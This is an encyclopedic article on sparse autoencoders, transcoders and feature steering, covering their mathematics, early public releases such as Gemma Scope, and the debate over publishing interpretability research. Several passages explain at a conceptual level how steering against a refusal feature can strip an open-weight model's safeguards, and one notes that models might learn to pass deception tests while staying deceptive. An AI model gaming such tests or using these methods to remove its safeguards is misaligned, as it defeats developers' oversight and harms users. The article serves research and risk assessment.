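# Open release and sale of sparse autoencoders, transcoders and steering tools

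## Feature dictionaries, steering and dual use

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and steering tools let people inspect or alter the internal activity of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders break that activity into thousands or millions of parts, many of which match a concept a person can name, such as legal language or Hebrew text. Steering tools strengthen or weaken one of those parts as the model generates text, which changes the output. Since 2023, AI laboratories, companies and volunteers have published such tools for anyone to download, and startups have sold access to them.

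Researchers and safety teams use these tools to study models and monitor them for bad behaviour, and developers use them to try to make models more capable. Some users of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) want to use them to remove safeguards, meaning the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and any filters around the model. Whether public release and commercial sale have changed the balance among these uses depends on how the tools work and on what the same people could already do without them.

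### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the result at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

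A neuron in an MLP is a single unit that outputs one number. Interpreting an MLP one neuron at a time mostly fails, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that one is active.

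The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four concepts as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since one active concept looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but this does little harm when concepts rarely occur together. Large networks have far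 more room for superposition. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about generalising from a toy network, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesised cause of neurons that respond to several concepts. There are probably other causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely concepts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds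 to two concepts, even though nothing is in superposition.

A direction in the activations seems to be a better unit of analysis than a neuron. Researchers call these directions features, but they haven't settled on a definition. Elhage and colleagues weighed three and preferred "a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. For users of a published tool, a feature is just a direction that the trained tool has isolated and that often corresponds to a describable concept. Some papers call this a "latent" to distinguish the two senses.

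### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a short sum of directions drawn from a long list. It is a small network with one hidden layer, and two formulas define it:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The activation x has n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and applies a sparsity rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. What remains is f, a list of M feature strengths, where M is much larger than n. The decoder multiplies f by a second matrix D and adds an offset c, which gives x̂, the rebuilt activation. The columns of D are the feature directions, and together with the encoder they make up a feature dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss:

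loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms conflict because using more features nearly always makes the rebuilt activation more accurate. Training usually also holds each feature direction to length one. Otherwise, a network could lower some versions of the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

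Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a dictionary of about 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. It reports that a human judge, who did not know which were features and which were neurons, scored the features as much easier to interpret.

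Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations has three directions: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for cooking, and (0.6, 0.8) for French recipes. The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written exactly with two features, as 1.2 of French text plus 1.6 of cooking, or with one, as 2 of French recipes, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the penalty on active features favours the description that uses only French recipes.

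Getting the encoder to produce that answer is difficult. If it takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and adds no offset, it gets 1.2 for French text, 1.6 for cooking and 2.0 for French recipes. The earliest SAEs for language models used a rule called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. With these encoder weights, ReLU keeps all three values, and the rebuilt activation is (2.4, 3.2), twice too large. Training with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty) can push the unwanted values below zero, but the penalty also applies to the feature that should be active. If French recipes has strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the feature has strength 1.8 instead of the correct 2. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and two newer rules avoid it.

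In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so no penalty term is needed. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ. Readings above θ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty then depends on the number of active features (the L0 penalty), not on their size. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss on a given activation unchanged, so ordinary training gets no signal for adjusting the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by using readings close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss changes as the threshold moves.

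In the toy example, TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.8 both keep only the French recipes feature, at its full strength of 2. They differ on a weaker activation such as (0.5, 0), where TopK still keeps one feature, French text at 0.5, and rebuilds the activation exactly, while JumpReLU keeps none. TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however simple or complicated, while the number varies under JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK at the same average sparsity, and often slightly better, and that randomly chosen features from the two were about equally interpretable. Both rules are widely used. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's public suite of SAEs, uses JumpReLU, and the Qwen team at the Chinese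 company Alibaba chose TopK for its own suite. For someone downloading a dictionary, the choice of rule matters much less than whether a dictionary exists for the right model and layer.

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly, so a feature dictionary is only a partial account of a model. Running a model on the rebuilt activations can make its predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions fell to the level expected from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

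### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, with no change to its parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's report on its suite, gives the common form:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activation at some layer, d is a direction and α is the strength. The model continues its computation from h′ instead of h. In the example, where h = (1.2, 1.6), steering along the French text direction, d = (1, 0), with α = 2 gives h′ = (3.2, 1.6). A negative α suppresses the direction, and α = −1.2 would remove the French component.

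The toy example also shows why steering has side effects. Pushing along the French text direction also raises the dot product with French recipes from 2 to 3.2, because the two directions overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable in a model that packs many features into few dimensions, so a strong push along one direction will disturb others.

Someone who wants to steer must first find a suitable d. One way is to collect texts that show the target property and texts that do not, run both sets through the SAE, and pick the features whose average strength differs most between them. Another is to search the dictionary's labels for the concept. A user can also steer without an SAE by subtracting the average raw activation on one set of texts from the average on the other and steering along the difference, which researchers call a steering vector. A user can train a probe on much the same texts. A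 probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as harmful intent, from activations. Lieberum and colleagues note that SAEs, unlike steering vectors and probes, can be very expensive and difficult to train, so any claim about what a published dictionary adds has to account for these cheaper alternatives.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a model at one point. It does not describe how the model got from one state to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with the transcoder, which has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty but a different target. Where an SAE takes in x and tries to return x, a transcoder takes in x and tries to return what the model's MLP would produce from x:

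loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and the last term is the L1 penalty. If the MLP turns (1.2, 1.6) into (0.5, −1), an SAE on the MLP's input is trained to reproduce (1.2, 1.6), while a transcoder is trained to output (0.5, −1). A good transcoder can therefore replace the MLP.

Transcoders make connections between features easy to compute. When one transcoder feature directly affects another in a later layer at the same token, the size of the effect is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. The strength depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection on every input. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method to compute which tokens in the vocabulary would most activate one feature in GPT-2 small, without looking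 at any example text. The results were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", because the feature responds to mainly Polish surnames. Transcoder features were also no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each type from a 410-million-parameter model, the team judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to mean much.

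A cross-layer transcoder goes further. Its features take their input at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The rebuilt output at layer 3, for instance, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

where f₁ holds the strengths of the features at layer 1, and D₁₃ is the decoder from layer 1 to layer 3. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced this design at Anthropic for drawing attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others, and finally the output, on one prompt. Letting a feature write to several layers makes the diagrams much simpler. It also costs more to train, and the fit is far from complete. With every MLP in an 18-layer model replaced, the largest version picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was a hard one, since it left out prompts on which the original model was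 more than 80% confident. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement may reach the same output by a different mechanism, which is why they check a graph by perturbing features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted changes follow.

### Labels

Training produces millions of numbered directions without names, too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model describe them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for this, presented in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It runs the model being studied and its SAE over ten million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. It then gives a second model (Llama 3.1 70B) forty short passages on which a given feature was active, with the relevant tokens marked, and prompts it for a brief description. To test the description, the pipeline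 gives it to another model with a mix of new passages, and that model must pick out those that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the descriptions at $200 per million features.

Labels are cheap enough to produce in large numbers, but they are not always right. Labels based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too narrow, while those based on passages drawn evenly from the whole range of activation strengths can be too broad to mean anything. Scoring can miss these errors. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an earlier method gave a high score to the label "stop", which is too broad. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that free-text labels can be vague and inconsistent, and that a structured notation produced more consistent labels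 that were equally accurate. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents propose rival labels and test them with new prompts, which produced better labels than writing them in one pass.

A feature's label usually summarises the text on which the feature is active, which may not match what happens when someone turns the feature up. A user who picks a feature for steering by its label alone is therefore guessing at the effect. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. They proposed a separate score for such features, based on the text a model produces under steering.

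### What a publisher can release or sell

Announcements often speak of "releasing" an interpretability tool as though this were one act. A publisher can hand over four different things.

The trained dictionary is a file containing the parameters E, D, b and c, plus any thresholds. Producing it takes most of the computation, and it fits one layer (or one set of layers) of one model. Its licence is separate from the model's. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope under a permissive Creative Commons licence, while the Gemma 2 models it describes have a custom licence.

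Code is the software that trains, runs or displays dictionaries. *circuit-tracer*, a free Python package, computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser, and lets the user set features to arbitrary values to see how the output changes. It requires a model and already trained transcoders.

A hosted browser or API leaves the dictionary files on the operator's computers. Visitors to a site such as Neuronpedia look up features and their labels on a web page, while an API lets a customer's software send requests and get results back. Gao and colleagues published code and dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but gave the public access to their GPT-4 dictionary only through a web viewer. Outsiders could look at its features but not steer with them. Even with the files, they would have needed access to GPT-4's activations to steer.

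A finished product packages some or all of this as a service, such as an already steered model, a monitor, or a platform for debugging or training. Its customers may never see a dictionary. Goodfire, a startup, has sold products under the names Ember and Silico.

The practical difference between these forms is whether the publisher can later withdraw access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall model weights once they are released, and that anyone can study, modify and share them on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats the risks of released weights as irreversible. The same reasoning applies to a dictionary or a code package, because both are files. The publisher can delete the original page but not the copies other people have made. A licence can forbid a use but cannot technically prevent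 it on a computer the publisher does not control.

The operator of a hosted service keeps that control. It can require accounts, log requests, block particular features, cut off a customer or shut the service down. But shutting it down only ends future access. Customers keep the outputs they already have, and if the underlying model is open-weight, a determined customer can train a replacement dictionary or make do with a steering vector.

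### Judging dual use

A tool is dual-use when the same operation can serve both protective and harmful ends, and steering is a clear example. If a feature helps a model refuse dangerous requests, steering with a positive coefficient α may make the model more cautious, while a negative α may make it comply. Both uses rely on the same dictionary and the same label that helped the user find the feature.

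Publishing the dictionary did not necessarily do much harm or much good. The same question has come up for open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for judging them by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what existing technology already allows. They found the research of the time insufficient to measure this for most kinds of misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their procedure in six steps: specify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, ask how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, adopted a similar definition of marginal risk that includes closed models among the technologies to compare.

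For interpretability tools, the relevant comparison is between open weights with the tool and the same weights without it, rather than between open weights and no open weights. Even without the tool, someone who holds the weights can already fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), compute steering vectors and train probes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards on open-weight models as "more easily removed" than those on closed ones. Each tool has three marginal effects, which need separate evidence.

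The tool's effect on defence and study is what it allows researchers to find, explain or prevent beyond what they could with a probe, a steering vector or careful prompting. Cost also matters, because a university group gains something when a laboratory gives away a dictionary the group could never have afforded to train, even if the method is old.

A feature dictionary's effect on capability is how much it improves a model's useful performance beyond what a developer with the same model and budget could achieve through ordinary training without the dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* proposes uses aimed at such improvement, including choosing evaluation data and reducing unwanted repetition.

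The marginal effect of these tools on the removal of safeguards is how much they increase harmful compliance, or save money, time or skill, compared with fine-tuning and other available methods. The comparison should also include damage to the model, since a model that no longer refuses but writes nonsense is of little use to an attacker. Suppressing refusal with a published feature shows that the tool can do the job, but measuring its marginal effect also requires running the cheaper method on the same model.

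This way of judging has known weaknesses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations of open models still make no systematic comparison with a baseline, and that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow as models improve and users modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small marginal increases in risk can accumulate into a large one. Both points apply to dictionaries. A feature that saves an attacker no effort on a weak model might matter on a stronger one, and a dictionary that adds little risk by itself might add more once someone else supplies good labels and easy software. The benefits can accumulate in the same way.

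## 2023 to mid-2024: whether to publish, and the first public dictionaries

Before anyone had published a dictionary for a large model, interpretability researchers were already arguing about whether to publish their work at all. Many of them did it for the sake of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and worried that a better understanding of neural networks would first help others build more capable ones. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out the considerations in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* and asked several colleagues for their views. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out, part by part, what a trained network computes, and its methods include SAEs and transcoders.

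### The case for publishing and the case for caution

Hobbhahn and Chan thought alignment was probably difficult enough to need many researchers building on each other's work, which secrecy would make much harder. Newcomers and people outside the main research groups see only what is public. Publications also help researchers find jobs and funding, and they attract academics to the field. Authors take more care over their results when they expect others to read them, and readers can catch some of the remaining mistakes.

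The same work could also make models more capable. A finding might suggest a better design or prompt someone else to look for one. Tools could speed up development, for example by letting engineers check whether a model has learned a particular concept yet. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, and of only two capability papers that named interpretability work as a core motivation. This didn't reassure them much, because they suspected that a tool's value for capabilities is roughly proportional to its value for alignment. If so, the lack of examples might only mean that interpretability was still too weak to help anyone.

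Publication is also nearly impossible to undo, and most people who read a machine-learning paper care more about performance than about alignment. Harm would probably come from a few exceptional results, so five harmless papers would be weak evidence that a sixth was safe. Another worry was that developers might train models against published tests for deception, and that the models could learn to pass while remaining deceptive in ways the tests do not cover.

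Hobbhahn and Chan recommended "differential publishing", which means matching the audience to the risk. Researchers would publish low-risk work widely, but would first show work with high potential to advance AI capabilities only to a few trusted people. The options ranged from a private document to an alignment forum, where most readers care about safety, then a public preprint and finally a major conference. Foundational insights seemed riskiest to them because such insights can change how people design or train models. Detection methods such as probes seemed safer, and further evidence for a known result seemed safer still. They advised researchers in doubt to ask someone more senior. They thought beginners without a mentor should mostly stop worrying, since a first project is very unlikely to do much harm.

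According to a footnote to the post, a sparse coding scheme for superposition would advance capabilities less than a fundamental insight that let people decode features everywhere in a network. An SAE is a sparse coding scheme, so a dictionary was fairly safe to publish under these rules.

Researchers disagreed about whether to publish. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a large community whose members shared research freely with each other, kept it from outsiders, and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transcoder work, opposed secrecy and thought that trying to track indirect effects on capabilities would paralyse the field. He cared more about which research people chose to do. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, made the related point that work too risky to publish often should not be done at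 all.

Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and commenters drew opposite conclusions from this. One argued that publishing must help alignment in relative terms, since a few extra people make a large difference to a small field. Under a later post on the same forum, another argued that the larger group would use any general finding first, especially as its task is easier. A reply to the second argument was, in effect, that one more way to improve a model may add nothing if many already exist, while a single workable method could matter a great deal for a problem that has none.

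### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The usual example of interpretability helping capabilities is H3, a language-model design that *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) proposed as a partial replacement for attention. Chan later recalled that alignment researchers' worry about H3 was one reason for the 2023 post.

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead carries a summary of the text, called the state, from one token to the next. This takes less computation for long texts (H3's grows as N log N for N tokens), but state space models had been worse at language. To find out why, *H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023) tested small models on two toy tasks. In the induction head task, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall,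 it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". Two-layer attention models scored 100% on both. Two existing state space models, S4D and GSS, scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the induction task, and 86% and 78% on recall, where guessing would give 25%. On a version of recall with longer sequences and more symbols, described in a blog post by Fu, Dao and colleagues, S4D and GSS scored only 20.1% and 27.1%.

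The H3 layer supplies the two missing abilities, remembering a token and comparing it with a later one. A state space model updates its state by the rule

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

where uᵢ is the input at token i, and A and B are matrices. H3 combines two such models. In one, A shifts the contents of the state along by a place, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b], so the state holds a record of the latest tokens. In the other, A is diagonal, which lets the state keep a value for the rest of the sequence. When the layer reaches "2" in the example, the shifting state still holds "a", and a multiplication lets "2" through into longer-term storage. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication releases the stored "2". With this layer, the two-layer model scored 100% on the induction task and 99.8% on recall.

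Fu and colleagues trusted these tasks because of interpretability research. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. They argued that this ability accounts for most in-context learning, meaning a model's use of patterns in its prompt. If so, a design that fails the toy tasks will probably be poor at language too. Fu and colleagues borrowed only this diagnosis and a sketch of how attention solves recall. The recall task comes from a 2016 paper on a different kind of network memory, and the layer's structure draws more on earlier work on state space models and forms of attention that need less computation.

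Results for models of about 125 million parameters show how much the gain depended on the diagnosis. A standard transformer had a perplexity of 20.6 (lower means better text prediction), GSS 24.0 and H3 21.0, so the layer built to pass the toy tasks closed most of the gap. The result that attracted attention was a hybrid, H3 with two attention layers put back, which beat the transformer with 19.6. But GSS with two attention layers scored 19.8, so most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer was available without the new layer. The hybrid also generated text at up to 2.4 times the transformer's speed because of the way state space models carry information forward, which is unrelated to induction heads.

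The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as the first real example of a danger of publishing that had seemed theoretical. Its author doubted that H3 or a successor, Hyena, would speed up AI progress much, but took the danger more seriously because of them. Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Since few new designs still work at large scale, he thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction, though he allowed that a single success could have a very large effect.

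Other commenters pointed out that interpretability had produced just as few advances in alignment. They discussed one exception, "activation additions", an early form of steering vector, which is itself dual-use.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts informal studies of odd behaviour in attention, and credits them with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Spillover is common under that broad definition, but much rarer if the term covers only attempts to reverse-engineer a network's computations.

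Newer designs have replaced H3. Hyena built on it, and Mamba, published in late 2023, again used a toy induction task as a test. The case shows that an idea in an interpretability paper can influence capability research, at least modestly. It is weak evidence about releasing dictionaries, because Fu and colleagues needed only the paper, not an SAE or steering tool.

### Dictionaries for GPT-2

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post had already distinguished tools from ideas, quoting the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. 1a3orn argued that people who think of interpretability as a search for one big insight underestimate the harm of secrecy. In 1a3orn's view, software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily.

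In February 2024, Bloom released some of the first public dictionaries, a set of twelve SAEs described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). The set has one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI published in 2019. Bloom trained them during the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS), which pairs new researchers with mentors. He chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it heavily, though he admitted that it was not a very capable model.

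Each dictionary has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 numbers in the model's activations. On average, between 12 and 71 features are active per token, depending on the layer. GPT-2 small's average prediction loss is about 3.3, and running it on rebuilt activations raised this to between 3.32 and 3.57 (a rise in perplexity from about 27 to between 28 and 36). The increase was very small for the early layers and noticeable for the last ones. The features Bloom displayed include one that makes the first names of presidents more likely, one for expressions of thanks or apology, and one for violence and conflict.

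The release saved other researchers a good deal of trial and error but very little money. Bloom had earlier spent 20 hours and perhaps $10 of rented computing on a dictionary of about 50,000 features. The new ones took about three hours each, so all twelve would cost under $20 at the same hourly rate. Tuning them was harder. A badly tuned SAE has many dead features, which never activate, or dense ones, which activate so often that they mean little, and Bloom said avoiding both had felt like "a bit of an art form". He published his settings, his training code and pages of example text along with the files.

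By the next day, a reader had found a mistake in the code. It affected "ghost gradients", an extra loss term meant to revive dead features by training them on whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bloom ran new tests and concluded that the dictionaries were still quite good, partly because he had also made them smaller, which leaves fewer features dead. This is a small but clear example of the outside checking that Hobbhahn and Chan had listed among the benefits of publishing.

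Members of Bloom's MATS cohort also released SAEs for GPT-2 small's attention layers with *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*. A download page titled *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* offers others, trained with code that Nanda had made public. Neuronpedia lists at least five sets for the model from February to July 2024, including one from OpenAI.

### OpenAI and GPT-4

OpenAI's set for GPT-2 small, the kind of dictionaries a volunteer could train for a few dollars, came out on 6 June 2024. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced it alongside the much larger study of GPT-4, whose dictionary the public could browse but not download. Only OpenAI could train that dictionary. It had 16 million features, about 650 times as many as one of Bloom's, and Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 million for Bloom's.

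The method was probably the more useful contribution. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of an SAE's features could die in training. They reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-feature dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power could now use the same method.

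The study also gave outsiders a reason to distrust a common measure of quality. Researchers often compared the damage done by an SAE with the damage done by setting the activations to zero, and reported the share of the loss that the SAE recovered. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure, even though it harmed GPT-4's performance as much as cutting its training compute by 90%. Setting a residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

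OpenAI also acknowledged that many features had no clear pattern, that there was no good way to check an interpretation, and that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. The company hoped to use features for monitoring and steering, and planned to test this on its frontier models. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the past month.

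### Claude 3 Sonnet and Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic had reported similar work two weeks earlier, on 21 May 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, including features for famous people and types of computer code. One dictionary had 34 million features, though Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million were alive. Anthropic did not release the dictionaries, and outsiders could not train their own because Claude's weights were also private.

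Anthropic did let the public try one steered model. Its researchers had found a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they "clamped" it, holding it at a chosen strength whatever the text. Clamping adds (s − f)d to the activation, where s is the chosen strength, f is the feature's natural strength on a token, and d is the feature's direction. The change is therefore largest on text unrelated to the bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and would write a love story about a car eager to cross it. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge.

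Willison (2024) wrote that the demonstration model seemed to be gone about 24 hours after its release. It was a hosted chatbot, so visitors could not choose another feature or keep a copy.

Even so, the demonstration raised fears of misuse. In UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a member of the lab imagined a model steered to favour a particular politician. This could happen, but the operator of a closed model is best placed to do it and needs no public dictionary. An operator could also produce the same bias through fine-tuning or hidden instructions, and Golden Gate Claude did not show whether steering would be harder to notice. It showed that turning up a feature could have an obvious effect on a large commercial model, but not that steering could make a useful, precise change. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) describes the original experiments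 as qualitative and examines the more practical question of whether steering can reduce social biases.

### Why GPT-2 could not settle the argument

Supporters of open release hoped that dictionaries would help people detect deception, monitor chatbots and correct their behaviour. Researchers could not test this on GPT-2 small, which continues text but had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. It therefore had no assistant behaviour to monitor or correct.

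The dictionaries for GPT-2 small could not cause the feared harms either. The model had not been trained to refuse requests, so no one could use its dictionaries to remove refusals. A developer might have used them to improve the model slightly, but by 2024 much better models were free to download. It was also unsafe to extrapolate from GPT-2 small to larger models. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and that returns from enlarging the dictionary diminish faster as the model grows.

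A real test needed a capable open-weight chat model with safeguards, a public dictionary for it, and a comparison with methods that need less compute. In mid-2024 those methods were ahead. Researchers showed that year that a single direction largely controls refusal in many open chat models, and they found it without an SAE.

The GPT-2 dictionaries had more effect on their users than on any model. Bloom suggested beginner projects that can run on modest hardware, such as looking for features that tend to occur together or features whose example texts are misleading. Later suites cover far more capable models, and TopK and JumpReLU have largely replaced the ReLU encoder and L1 penalty that he used. Neuronpedia still listed Bloom's dictionaries in 2026, beside much newer tools.

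## July 2024 to early 2025: Gemma Scope and tests of its usefulness

In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a suite of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Anyone could download the SAEs and the models, which include chat versions with safeguards. This let researchers test SAEs against methods that need less compute, using a chat model with safeguards. In tests the following year, the SAEs mostly performed worse than those methods.

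### What the suite contains

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the 2-billion-parameter model, which has 26 layers, and the 9-billion-parameter model, which has 42. They covered only three of the 46 layers in the 27-billion-parameter model. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and about a million features, and most come in several versions that differ in how many features are active at once. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting every version, and more than 30 million features, though many of these probably overlap. It also includes a set of transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model.

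Nearly all the SAEs were trained on base models, which have not had chat training. To test whether they would still work after it, Lieberum and colleagues ran the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model on activations rebuilt by the base model's SAEs. Its predictions were only slightly worse than with SAEs trained on the chat model. The researchers suggested that chat training may mostly change how strongly a model uses its existing features. The result means that SAEs for a base model also give their users, whether well-meaning or not, a fairly good description of the chat version, which has safeguards.

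The main measure of quality was delta loss, the amount by which a model's prediction loss rises when rebuilt activations replace the originals. This avoids the comparison with zeroed activations that had made OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary look nearly perfect. Lieberum and colleagues also reported the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing x̄. The two measures can give different results. SAEs for the residual stream had about the same FVU as those for MLP and attention outputs but harmed predictions more, probably because one MLP adds only a small part of what the residual stream carries. Delta loss was lowest on mathematics problems and highest on a multilingual collection, perhaps because the training text was mostly English.

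Neither measure shows whether a dictionary is useful, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no agreed test of quality. Their paper ends with a list of open problems for other researchers, including using SAEs on real tasks "compared to fair baselines". The suggested tasks included detecting and fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), finding new jailbreaks, and comparing feature steering with steering vectors.

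### Why a laboratory had to make it

The suite took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma models over billions of tokens and saved the activations, about 20 pebibytes in all, which would fill more than 20,000 one-terabyte drives. Eight billion tokens from a single place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than rerunning the model once to regenerate them. Training one SAE at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they built servers that let several training runs share the same data.

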